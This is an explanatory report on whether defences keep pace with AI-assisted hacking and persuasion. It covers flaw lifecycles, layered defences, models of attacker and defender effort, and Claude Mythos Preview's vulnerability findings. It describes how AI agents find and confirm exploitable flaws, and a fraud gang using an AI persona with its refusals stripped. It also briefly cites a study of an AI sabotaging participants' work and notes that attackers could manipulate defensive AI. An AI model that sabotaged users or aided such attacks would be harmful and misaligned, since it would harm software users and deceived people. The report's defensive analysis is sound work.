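# Whether defences can keep pace with AI hacking and persuasion

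## What it means for defences to keep pace

Large language models are artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. Code is text too, so the same system can search a program for mistakes and argue with someone about tax policy. Both abilities have ordinary, useful applications, but they also help people who want to break into computers or push others into beliefs and decisions. AI systems now find flaws in software faster than its owners repair them, and in written conversation they shift opinions further than expert human persuaders do.

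Defenders have usually used several barriers against both hacking and persuasion. Whether those barriers still limit the harm when the attacker has a capable AI system depends on what happens at each stage of an attack and on what counts as a successful defence.

### The life of one flaw

In an invented example, a small company sells a program that dental practices use to book appointments. In March 2023, one of its programmers adds a page where patients can upload a photograph of their insurance card. She means the page to accept only pictures, but her check is too weak, and a stranger can use the page to run his own program on the practice's server. Nobody notices the flaw, and the company ships the new version to 3,000 practices.

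Her mistake is a vulnerability (or "flaw" for short), an error in software that lets someone do what the system should forbid. The CVE Program's *Terminology*, a glossary from the international effort to catalogue such flaws, adds that exploiting the error must damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means somebody can read what they shouldn't, change what they shouldn't, or stop the system from working. The upload page allows all three. A misspelt button on the same page isn't a vulnerability, because it allows none of them. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to break into a system or misuse it. Building one may take real effort, even for someone who knows exactly where the flaw is.

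Two years later a researcher finds the flaw and reports it privately to the company. An organisation authorised to number flaws in that kind of product gives it an identifier, a description and references, and the CVE Program then posts the record on its public list. Each entry on the list is called a CVE, and its main use is to let people who discuss a flaw be sure they mean the same one. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a separate catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which are those on record as used in real attacks.

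Meanwhile the company writes a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, and publishes it on 10 June 2025. The patch doesn't protect a practice until the practice installs it. Some do so within days, others wait for the technician's monthly visit, and one has a server in a cupboard, which the staff have forgotten about.

An attacker can exploit the flaw at any time from March 2023 until a given practice installs the patch, and the usual term depends on when he does it. Before 10 June the flaw is a zero-day as *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for Google's yearly count, meaning that somebody attacks it before a patch is public. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment written with guidance from over 100 experts, defines a zero-day more narrowly, as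 a flaw the software's provider does not yet know about. The two definitions differ for the weeks when the company has the researcher's report and is still working on the repair. Google's definition suits a question about defence better, because the dentists have nothing to install during those weeks, even though the company knows about the flaw.

After 10 June the flaw is an n-day, meaning that it is public and has a fix, but stays open wherever nobody has installed the fix. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* uses the word in much this way. Some statistics use a stricter definition. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) summarises a count in which the security firm Mandiant reserves "n-day" for flaws that attackers first exploited after the patch came out. A flaw exploited before then remains a zero-day permanently in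 Mandiant's count, whereas the wider definition makes it an n-day once a fix is released, which is closer to what a practice with an unpatched server experiences.

Attackers can have weeks to exploit a flaw before a patch is available, as they did with Oracle's E-Business Suite, a program that companies use to run their operations. They were exploiting flaws in it by 9 August 2025, and Charrier and colleagues trace suspicious activity back to 10 July. Executives at many organisations began to receive extortion emails in late September. Even a customer who installed every patch on the day it appeared could have been among the victims.

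### Layers in an office and in a conversation

Suppose that on 5 July the attacker reaches a group of six dental practices that has not installed the patch, and takes control of its booking server. How much damage he can do then depends on the group's other protections. Defence in depth means putting several different protections in a row so that one failure does not decide the outcome.

On the server he finds an employee's password and tries it on the patient records. That login also requires a code from the employee's phone, which he doesn't have. He looks for other machines to attack, but the group's technician has divided the network into separate zones, and the equipment between them blocks connections from the booking server to payroll and X-rays. Around three in the morning he starts copying out what he can reach. Monitoring software detects gigabytes going to an unfamiliar address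 from a machine that normally sends very little at night, and alerts the technician, who disconnects it. If all of this had failed and the attacker had scrambled every file and demanded a ransom, the group could still have rebuilt its systems from backups on drives it keeps off the network.

These protections do different jobs, so it is a mistake to add them up as if they were interchangeable. Backups don't help patients whose records the attacker has already copied, and monitoring is of little use if nobody answers the alert. Protections can also fail together. If one administrator's password opens the records, the monitoring console and the backup drives, the office has fewer independent protections than it appears to. The chance that they all fail at once therefore has to be calculated separately.

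Bengio and colleagues list extra login checks, network zones and offline backups among the measures that could help society withstand AI-assisted attacks. Their examples come from experience with attackers who had no AI, and they found little concrete evidence on how well such measures work against AI-assisted attacks.

A conversation has layers too. A retired teacher, for example, might receive a friendly message from "Daniel", an AI system that a fraud gang uses to pose as an investment adviser.

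- The first protection concerns who may contact her. Her messaging service can block new accounts that write to thousands of strangers.
- Another concerns what the model will say. Its developer may have trained it to refuse to impersonate an adviser, or may watch for accounts that ask it to. An open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, weakens this layer a good deal, since the gang can strip out the refusals and run the model on its own machines where no developer is watching.
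- Then there is what she can check. If Daniel names a firm, she can look for it in the financial regulator's register, or ask her son.
- Last comes how long she waits before acting. A bank that holds a first payment to a new recipient for a day gives her time to do the checking, away from Daniel.

The comparison with the office only partly applies to political persuasion. A bank can delay a payment because money leaves an account at a definite moment, but there is no such moment when someone forms an opinion about immigration. There is also no public register of correct views on immigration, although someone can check the factual claims used to persuade people. The layers of defence that look strongest against fraud are therefore weaker against political persuasion, and we can infer little about how well defences work against one from measuring how well they work against the other.

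Hacking and persuasion overlap in social engineering, which means deceiving a person into giving access, money or information. If the attacker calls the dental receptionist, poses as technical support and gets her to read out the code on her phone, he gets past the login without exploiting a software flaw.

### Persuasion, manipulation and how to measure them

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. A doctor who explains the evidence for a vaccine is persuading, and most people would welcome that.

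Many cases fall between honest persuasion and manipulation. A chatbot might give only true statistics but leave out every one that points the other way. A companion app might agree with whatever its lonely user already thinks. Bengio and colleagues report that experts often contrast manipulation with "rational persuasion", honest argument that leads people to beliefs they authentically endorse, but that researchers dispute how to draw the line in practice. A developer who wants a model to avoid manipulation has to turn this distinction into training examples, and if the rule is too broad, the model also stops helping with tutoring, health advice and ordinary debate.

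One experiment in their survey shows a possible drawback of such a rule. Researchers instructed GPT-4 to reduce people's belief in a conspiracy theory over three turns of conversation. Among 2,190 participants, belief fell by 16.5 percentage points, and the change was still there two months later. A defence that simply made people harder to persuade would also have prevented this change.

Experimenters usually ask people how far they agree with a statement, let them talk with the AI system, and ask again. The measure that matters most here, the persuasive effect, adds a comparison group. Participants mark their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. Chance decides who discusses the topic with the AI and who has an unrelated conversation, about gardening perhaps. The persuasive effect is then the average change in the one group minus the average change in the other:

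persuasive effect = (after − before, topic conversation) − (after − before, unrelated conversation)

Suppose both groups start at 40, and those who discussed the topic end at 52 while those who talked about gardening end at 42. The effect is 10 percentage points, not 12, because people's answers drift a little when they are asked the same question twice, and the gardening group's drift was 2 points.

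An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest did not move. It measures answers on a questionnaire, which people can change without later voting or spending differently. It also does not separate honest argument from deception, since both can change answers. Effects reported in points are not always comparable either. In the same survey by Bengio and colleagues, one study of 108 people reports a rise of 40 percentage points, but this is a rise in the rate of errors participants made on a task when an AI system tried to sabotage their work, so it cannot be compared with changes of opinion.

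Another quantity is claim density, the number of checkable factual claims in one conversation. "Rents in the city rose by 4% last year" counts as one, while "Rents are a disgrace" isn't checkable and doesn't count. A reader has some chance of checking two or three claims during the conversation, but very little chance of checking thirty.

"Superhuman" here means better than the best humans tested at a stated task. A superhuman persuader may still have only a small effect. If the best human debaters in a trial shift opinion by 4 points on a 100-point scale and an AI system shifts it by 8, the system is superhuman at that task, but it has moved the average listener by only 8 points. The task needs to be stated because success at one task may not carry over to a harder one. Bengio and colleagues note that in 2025 one AI system finished in the top 3% of a hacking contest at high-school level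 and then solved none of the problems in a professional one.

### Three standards for a defence

The strictest standard would require defences to stop every attempt at hacking or persuasion. This is hard to meet for software because defenders have to secure every asset and entry point, while an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert consultation in the United States, treats this asymmetry as basic to the field. Organisations did not meet the standard before AI, so failing to meet it now is not evidence of AI's effect. For persuasion, the standard isn't even desirable, because a population whose minds no conversation could change would be in serious trouble.

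A more workable standard is to keep total harm below a bound. Over a year, total harm is roughly the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the average loss from a success:

H = N × p × L

With 1,000 attempts, a success rate of 2% and an average loss of €50,000, the harm comes to €1 million. Defenders can lower N by blocking accounts, p with patches and login codes, and L with network zones and backups. The choice of bound is partly political. A country might accept a certain yearly loss from invoice fraud but not a comparable loss from attacks on hospitals. Averages also hide rare disasters, so a sensible bound includes a separate limit on the worst single event.

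The remaining standard is "keeping pace" in the literal sense, meaning that harm does not grow as capability grows. If AI multiplies the attempts in the example by ten and everything else stays the same, harm rises to €10 million. To hold it at €1 million, defenders must cut the success rate to 0.2%, cut the average loss to €5,000, or combine smaller cuts, such as to 0.5% and €20,000. Defences can meet this standard but not the bound if harm is steady but intolerably large. They can also meet the bound for now but fail this standard if harm is small but doubling every year.

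Defences should be judged by the bound and the no-growth test, not by whether they achieve perfect prevention, but both tests are hard to apply. The National Academies find no widely accepted framework for evaluating AI systems' cyber capabilities or tracking how they change, so one side of the no-growth comparison is poorly measured. The other side is hard to interpret, because a rise in recorded attacks may come from AI, better detection or something unrelated. For persuasion, L itself is hard to measure. Fraud losses can be counted in euros, but there is no agreed unit for a mistaken belief, so researchers rely on the size of an effect, how long it lasts and how many people it reaches.

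Whether harm grows with capability depends largely on the offence-defence balance, meaning how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it. Bengio and colleagues don't conclude which side has the advantage in cyberattacks, because the same skill at finding flaws helps both intruders and the software makers trying to patch those flaws first. Their evidence stops before December 2025, so it covers no models released in 2026.

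The National Academies expect AI to favour attackers in the near term, since it speeds up scouting, finding flaws and social engineering more readily than it speeds up monitoring, checking alerts, coordinating a response and installing patches. The dental program shows why this is plausible. An AI system that finds the upload flaw in an afternoon may save the attacker and the company the same months of searching, but the company's patch still has to reach 3,000 practices. In the longer run, the National Academies think the advantage could shift to defenders if investment and coordination continue.

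## When several layers of defence limit harm

An attacker who controls the dental group's booking server must still get past three defences to copy the patient records: the login code on an employee's phone, the barriers between network zones, and a filter that blocks large transfers to unfamiliar addresses. Suppose he gets past the code 10% of the time, the barriers 20% of the time and the filter 5% of the time. These figures are invented to illustrate when layers work well together.

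### A thousand attempts on one office

If the layers are independent, so that passing one makes the next no easier, his chance of passing all three is the product of the separate chances:

p = 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001

Three rather leaky obstacles together stop 999 attempts in 1,000. But he may try again. If failure costs him nothing and the attempts are independent of each other, his chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is

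P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 1,000 attempts this comes to about 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%.

Attempts used to be too expensive for this to matter much. Traditional defences depend on attackers lacking the resources to get through many layers at every target, according to *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026). Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that many companies have relied on this. Skilled attackers were scarce, so a firm with old software and hardly any security staff could reasonably expect to be left alone. In a UK government survey they cite, only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, the kind of login code the dental group uses. Murphy and Stone expect AI to cut the cost of each additional attack, which would make such firms worth attacking.

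One response is to strengthen a single layer. Suppose the technician redesigns the network zones so that only 2% of attempts cross them, a tenth of the previous share. An attacker who makes a thousand attempts now has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, but one who makes 10,000 is back at 63%.

Detection works differently, because it limits how many attempts he gets. Suppose the zones stay as they were, but half of all failed attempts lead the technician to notice the intruder and throw him out for good. If d is the chance that a failure ends this way, his chance of ever succeeding is

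s = p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

The intruder's campaign must end in success or eviction, and s is the chance that it ends in success. When d is 0.5, s is about 0.2%, however patient he is, because he gets only two attempts on average. Even mediocre detection helps. If the technician catches one failure in ten, s is about 1%, and if she catches one in a hundred, it is about 9%.

A real intrusion may offer the defender more chances than this. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that attackers commonly have to take several actions to complete an attack, and each is an opportunity for detection. If an intrusion takes ten steps and each has an independent 20% chance of alerting someone, about 11% of intruders reach the end unnoticed.

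But the eviction has to last. If an attacker can easily return the next day through another stolen password or another flaw, 500 visits of two attempts each bring the chance of success back to 63%, the same as 1,000 attempts in a row. The same calculation applies to a gang that attacks 500 similar offices once each. The gang has a 63% chance of breaking into at least one, even though each office's risk is only 0.2%.

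### When one weakness opens every layer

All of this assumed independence. Now suppose that 2% of the time a single weakness opens all three layers, such as an administrator's password that works everywhere. If c is the chance of that shared weakness, one attempt succeeds with probability

P = c + (1 − c) × p = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021

This is about 2.1%, roughly 21 times the earlier figure, and the shared weakness accounts for almost all of it. The technician's improved zones would lower it only to 2.0%, while halving the chance of the shared weakness would lower it to 1.1%. As AI makes attempts easier, she therefore gains more from keeping the layers independent and catching failures than from perfecting any one layer.

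How much an attacker gains from repeated attempts depends on the kind of weakness. If 2% of offices have an all-purpose password, an attacker can use it to get into those offices on the first try, but more tries won't make it work at the others. But if an administrator has an independent 2% chance of falling for each deceptive message, an attacker who sends a hundred has about an 87% chance that at least one will succeed.

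GitBook, a platform that hosts software documentation, suffered a breach of this kind on 2 November 2026. According to Hackaday (2026), the attacker used a flaw in the login system to pose as GitBook staff. He used that access to obtain the credentials of a badly configured app, which let him into the company's internal code and eventually led him to a key for its account with the network provider Cloudflare. He used that key to get the secrets that control the whole infrastructure. Passing each barrier gave him the means to pass the next, so treating the four as independent and multiplying their small probabilities of failure would have badly understated the risk. GitBook took its platform offline for about 16 hours to replace every secret and rebuild.

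### When two people find the same flaw

Defenders can also try to keep the attacker out of the booking server by removing flaws before he uses them. Finding more of them doesn't necessarily help as much as the totals suggest. Suppose the defender removes 90% of all flaws in a program and the attacker already holds ten. If each of his ten had the same 90% chance of removal, the chance that he still has at least one is

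1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The defender would have to remove 99% of the flaws to bring this down to about 10%. A surviving flaw may still be useless to an attacker who can't turn it into an exploit or get past the other layers.

The calculation also assumes that the defender is no more likely to remove the flaws an attacker has found than any others. Whether that is right depends on how often two parties find the same flaw independently, which is called rediscovery. If rediscovery is rare, a company that receives a private report can take its time over the patch, because probably nobody else knows about the flaw. But the patch then does little to hinder attackers, who have mostly found other flaws. If rediscovery is common, every reported flaw is urgent to patch, and each patch is more likely to remove one that an attacker has found.

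Older evidence suggested that different people rarely find the same flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, recount Eric Rescorla's 2005 argument that attackers are unlikely to have found the flaws defenders find, so defenders' searches barely reduce the number of flaws available to attackers. They add that the most sophisticated analysis available to them, a 2017 RAND study, supported this claim but did not settle it. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, cite a historical estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. At that rate, the chance that someone else finds a reported flaw during the 90 days that researchers commonly give a software maker is about 1.5%. Lbath and colleagues note that the 90-day practice assumes discovery is this rare.

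In August 2026, by contrast, the developers of OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely, reported "a number of cases" in which a different researcher independently found a flaw that AI tools had already identified. OpenSSH's *release 10.5* (2026) concludes that adversaries who don't report flaws can probably find them too, and announces more frequent releases so that fixes reach users sooner. The developers repeated the remark in November. They gave no count, so we can't use their remark to replace the 5.7% with a new rate, but they read the flaw reports themselves and were confident enough in the pattern to change their release schedule.

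*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of how much AI searches overlap. The researchers gave ten small, cheap models code containing 95 published flaws, without describing the flaws, which had all been found by the AI tool of the researchers' own company, AISLE. The best model found 65 of them over four passes. In the runs where a model first prepared a short security briefing on the code, 21 of the flaws were found by all ten models and 11 by none. Each task made the search much easier by pointing the models to between one and seven files, including the vulnerable one. The experiment therefore measures whether a model recognises a flaw in code it is given, not whether it would have looked there.

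Of the 21 flaws that every model found, 18 were in JavaScript or PHP, languages common in web applications. Nine of the 11 that every model missed were in C, the language of widely used infrastructure such as OpenSSL. On average, one pass found 68% of what the same model found in four passes. Single passes by four different models together found slightly more than four passes by the best model.

Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, suspects that an attacker and a defender searching the same code with the same model would find much the same flaws. An attacker who wants flaws that the defender has missed therefore has a reason to use a different model and run it more often. Chauvin points out that attackers can work to reduce the overlap, and that they already do this with fuzzing, the automated testing of programs on large numbers of unusual inputs, by concentrating on code they know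 nobody has fuzzed.

### More effort on both sides

What happens, then, if AI makes both sides much better at finding flaws? Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives an answer. Let N be the number of flaws in the software, A the number the attacker's effort would find, and D the number the defender's effort would find. The expected number that the attacker has found and the defender hasn't is

S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

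The attacker finds min(N, A) flaws, and the fraction is the share of flaws that the defender has missed. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the two sides are equally capable. If each side finds 10, the attacker can expect to have 9 that the defender has missed. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect to have 25. Beyond that the number falls, to 9 if each finds 90 and to zero if each finds all 100.

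Growing investment thus favours attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe derive a similar curve for armies along a border, where small forces leave gaps where an invader can concentrate its troops and large ones cover the whole border.

The model assumes that the flaws one side finds are uncorrelated with those the other finds, that nobody introduces new flaws during the period, and that the number of flaws each side finds rises in proportion to its effort until none are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that allowing for correlated discoveries or diminishing returns doesn't overturn the basic pattern, and that more correlation helps the defender. If AI has made it more common for both sides to find the same flaws, then in this model it has helped the defender.

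New flaws are a bigger difficulty. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to gain a decisive advantage only if they find large majorities of their flaws faster than new ones appear. Lbath and colleagues leave open whether searching ever uses flaws up, because one study found no clear depletion in mature software, while another found that flaws declined in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits. The model also counts a flaw as dealt with once the defender finds it, although any of the 3,000 dental practices that hadn't installed the patch would still be vulnerable.

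### Who gains, and for how long

Nobody can observe N, so nobody knows which side of the peak a given program is on. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, and gave only selected partners access to it. Chauvin guesses that this model and earlier tools together found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code the model reviewed. If so, no later model can find as many in that code again. Chauvin reasons that severe flaws are often easy to spot for anyone who reads the right passage looking for them, and that until recently nobody had read most of this code for that purpose.

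Chauvin describes the search for flaws as having moved from "sparse" to "dense". Attackers benefit when both sides sample a little of a huge body of code, because the two rarely find the same flaws, but they run out of flaws to exploit once the defender searches nearly all of it. However, the 70–80% figure is a personal guess, and Chauvin notes that some flaws may be harder to spot by reading code, such as those that depend on the exact timing of two operations. Even if the guess is right, an attacker holding ten flaws from the same code would have about a 94% chance of keeping at least one that the defender had missed, unless their finds overlapped more than chance would suggest.

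Chauvin also expects a dangerous transition in 2026 and 2027. Attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, which endangers everyone who hasn't installed it. Some old devices can't be patched at all. Despite being optimistic about the long run overall, Chauvin thinks AI may favour attackers for a long time in intrusions into live networks.

Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, reaches a similar view. Once a defender patches a flaw, attackers can no longer use it against that system, and AI tools that search code before release could leave new software with few easily found flaws. His exceptions are old software without a security team and systems that customers have not yet updated. He acknowledges that the forecast could fail if AI turns out to be good at finding flaws in commercial programs with secret code, and bad at writing secure code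 or reliable patches. It could also fail if subtle flaws remain plentiful or attackers learn to manipulate the defensive AI systems themselves. Schneier suspects that the problem of manipulation may have no complete solution.

The argument that attackers have the advantage starts from the idea that mistakes harm them less than they harm defenders. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, observe that an attacker can adjust a failed attempt and run it again with few consequences, whereas a defender's false alarm interrupts legitimate work. Attackers can therefore use an unreliable AI system sooner than defenders can. They also hypothesise that randomness in AI searches will lead the two sides to different flaws. OpenSSH's experience counts against the stronger versions of that hypothesis, though the variation between passes in HoF-Bench gives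 it some support.

Guo and colleagues claim this advantage only for the short term. They think it could pass to defenders in the longer term, since defenders may get early access to new models, generate and check patches automatically, and use mathematical proofs to rule out whole classes of flaw. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) argues that the advantage will last, because the number of possible attack combinations keeps growing even as defensive models improve. That conclusion seems hasty, because a larger space of possible attacks helps an attacker only if enough of them work, and a design that makes one kind of memory error impossible removes every combination that depends on it.

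Some experimental evidence also suggests that attackers don't inevitably have the advantage. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports contests in which AI agents broke into opponents' machines while defending their own and keeping them running. When a defence counted only if the service stayed available, attackers' and defenders' success rates did not differ by a statistically significant amount. That doesn't prove the two sides were equal, and a contestant can repair its own machine straight away, without waiting for thousands of customers to install a fix.

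### A race between discovery, repair and attack

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula has no place for such waiting. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, add it by treating repair as a queue. In their model, programmers create flaws at rate γ. The defender discovers each flaw after a random delay, at rate δ, and works through the repair queue at rate μ. Meanwhile attackers gather. Each one draws in others at rate λ, and exploits the flaw and leaves at rate θ, so the crowd around an open flaw tends to grow at rate κ = λ − θ. The expected number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if

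δ > κ and μ − γ > κ

Here μ − γ is the repair capacity left over after keeping up with new flaws. The outcome depends on the slower of the two defensive rates, because a flaw that lingers at either stage keeps attracting attackers. The average can be infinite because a few flaws stay open for a very long time while the number of attackers drawn to them keeps growing, not because every flaw is attacked endlessly. Real attackers are finite in number and lose interest, and Cosandal and colleagues also analyse a version in which interest fades.

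In the paper's main example, attackers grow at 0.15, discovery runs at 0.25 and spare repair capacity is 0.20, which gives 34 expected exploits per flaw. Suppose AI then doubles the rates at which attackers arrive and draw in others, as well as the defender's rates of discovery and repair. Spare repair capacity rises to 1.20, but attacker growth rises to 0.55 and discovery only to 0.50, so the expected number of exploits becomes unbounded.

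This result about evenly matched progress depends on holding two rates fixed: how fast programmers create flaws, and how fast attackers finish and leave. If AI doubled those rates too, everything would happen twice as fast and the expected number would remain 34. The result for uneven progress depends less on such assumptions. In an earlier queueing model, *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), giving AI only to attackers raised the rate of successful exploits disproportionately.

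Cosandal and colleagues' advice on dividing a fixed total capacity between discovery and repair is more robust, since it also applies when attackers lose interest. The defender does best by making δ equal to μ − γ. In the doubled example, shifting capacity from repair to discovery until both rates are 0.85 reduces the expected number of exploits under their formula from infinity to about four.

Many organisations may need to shift capacity the other way, from finding flaws to repairing them. The model describes a steady state in which flaws join the repair queue only as fast as programmers create them, but an AI search of old code can find decades of accumulated flaws within months. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) argues that faster discovery is not enough as a defence in that situation, because findings can arrive faster than an organisation can check them and then write and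 install fixes. A team that receives 40 findings a month and can repair 30 has 120 waiting after a year. If rediscovery is as common as the OpenSSH developers suspect, outsiders will also know about some of them.

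## How AI systems find and exploit software flaws

The AI searches that fill such repair queues follow a fairly simple procedure. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the one Anthropic used for the model's thousands of findings. The researchers put a program and its source code in a sealed environment without internet access, asked the model in about a paragraph to find a vulnerability, and then left it to work alone.

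### Reading, guessing and testing

A model searching the dental booking program might read the code for the upload page and find that its check for pictures is weak. The programmer assumed that any file that passed her check would be a picture. To test whether that assumption can fail, the model runs its own copy of the program, uploads a harmless test file and checks whether the server runs it. If it does, the model writes a report with steps to reproduce the result. If not, the model drops the idea and continues reading the code.

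Many copies of a model searching the same project would tend to find the same flaw repeatedly, so the researchers gave each copy a different file to focus on. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that handles logins or data from strangers may get a 5. The copies started with the highest-rated files. At the end, another copy read each report and filtered out flaws that were real but would affect almost nobody.

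Language models can describe flaws that don't exist, so the test is needed to make their reports believable. Most of the published examples are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. A standard tool detects these errors as they happen, so a crash confirms the flaw. Carlini and colleagues chose memory errors partly because they are easy to confirm. When the researchers used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to search Firefox, all 112 flaws they reported to the browser's makers were real. The dental upload flaw wouldn't cause a crash, and an automatic check for it would need a description of what the page is supposed to forbid.

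Fuzzing also relies on crashes to reveal flaws, but it doesn't involve reading the code, so it struggles with conditions that random input almost never produces. Mythos Preview found a flaw that depends on such a condition in FFmpeg, a video-processing library that researchers have fuzzed heavily for years. FFmpeg used a certain number to mean that a part of the picture had no owner, but in a frame cut into more than 65,000 pieces, a real piece would get the same number. Ordinary videos have only a few pieces per frame, so fuzzers and human reviewers had missed the flaw for 16 years. It wasn't critical, and Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily exploit it. Chauvin adds that fuzzing takes a lot of work to set up, has covered little of the code in many important projects, and hardly reaches network protocols.

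Human reviewers can also reason about code, but they are scarce and slow. OpenBSD had been audited for years, yet Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in it that let a stranger crash a machine over the network. The code checked only one end of a range of numbers. That is usually harmless, but an absurd value could make the program treat the same number as both too low and too high. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, though nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

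### Proving a flaw and proving there is none

A working attack proves that a program has a flaw, and a computer can often check the attack in seconds. No comparable check can show that a program is free of flaws, because a search that finds none may have missed some.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a component has a serious flaw, and that a search finds such a flaw half the time. After one search that finds nothing, the chance that the flaw is there is

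(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5) ≈ 33%

After three searches that find nothing, the chance that the program has a flaw is still about 11%, whereas one confirmed attack would have raised it to 100%. Even the 11% assumes that the searches are independent. More searches by the HoF-Bench models, for instance, might do little to rule out flaws like those that all ten models missed. Mathematical proof can exclude some kinds of flaw, but somebody must first state exactly what the program should and shouldn't do.

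The same difference affects how quickly models can learn. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. It is easy to score clearly whether an exploit worked, but not whether a network is secure. Patches are somewhere in between, because a good one has to remove the flaw without breaking anything else or opening a new hole, and tests cover only part of that. Easy checking also further reduces the effort attackers spend on failed attempts, since a computer can discard them without anyone reading them.

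This argument is about how fast attacking skill could grow, and it may not explain Mythos Preview's skill. Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic didn't explicitly train the model to find or exploit flaws, and they attribute its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Defenders can also use easy verification by attacking their own software first. When a report includes a working demonstration, the maintainer has much less work to do to decide whether the flaw is real, and Chauvin observes that the industry has begun to ask for demonstrations instead of long written reports.

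### What Mythos Preview found

By late May 2026, Anthropic had used the model to search for flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports 23,019 findings, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws but only 62.4% as high or critical, so the model had overestimated the severity of about 31% of these real flaws.

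Software maintainers have rated flaws as less severe than Claude has. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, looked at findings that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

By 2 November the total had reached 37,966 candidates, including some from other Claude models, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94.2% of them, while maintainers had patched 629. We can't apply the 94.2% to all the candidates, because *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis before anyone has checked it, and Anthropic gives priority to the findings that look most serious. The rate also includes previously reported flaws and real flaws that the maintainers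 are unlikely to fix, for instance because the faulty code is normally unreachable.

Garrity questions the confirmation rate because Anthropic's public ledger listed 247 findings as withdrawn or duplicate and only 202 as fixed. But Anthropic marks an entry as withdrawn when an edit to its details creates a new entry, so many of the 247 may not be mistakes. Many of the findings Anthropic reported did duplicate its other findings, though, and it lowered several of its totals in November after discovering this.

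Even a perfect confirmation rate wouldn't show how many flaws the model missed, because it covers only those the model reported. The number missed matters more to a defender who hopes to leave attackers no flaws to exploit.

### How far it goes beyond earlier models

Earlier models were already good at finding flaws. *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (Axios, February 2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source code. The model had much more trouble turning flaws into exploits. When Anthropic had it try to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, that model produced 181 working exploits. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, which limits the damage from a successful exploit, so these exploits alone wouldn't have given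 an attacker control of an ordinary user's computer.

Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. In another case, the model found a memory error in software that cloud companies use to keep their customers' systems apart, but couldn't build a working exploit for it.

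*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI with Chauvin, examines the public evidence on finding flaws and building exploits separately. It combines about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit building, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Epoch AI concludes that the improvement in building exploits was large, but is unsure how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws.

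Its main caveat is about funding. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of newly published high- and critical-severity flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar funding. Chauvin believes that this funding accounts for a lot of Mythos Preview's discoveries.

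The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had reportedly run several AI scanners on their code before Mythos Preview searched it. The model reported five flaws, but only one was real, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. This is good evidence that older tools can clean up a heavily examined project, but a better model would have little left to find in such a project.

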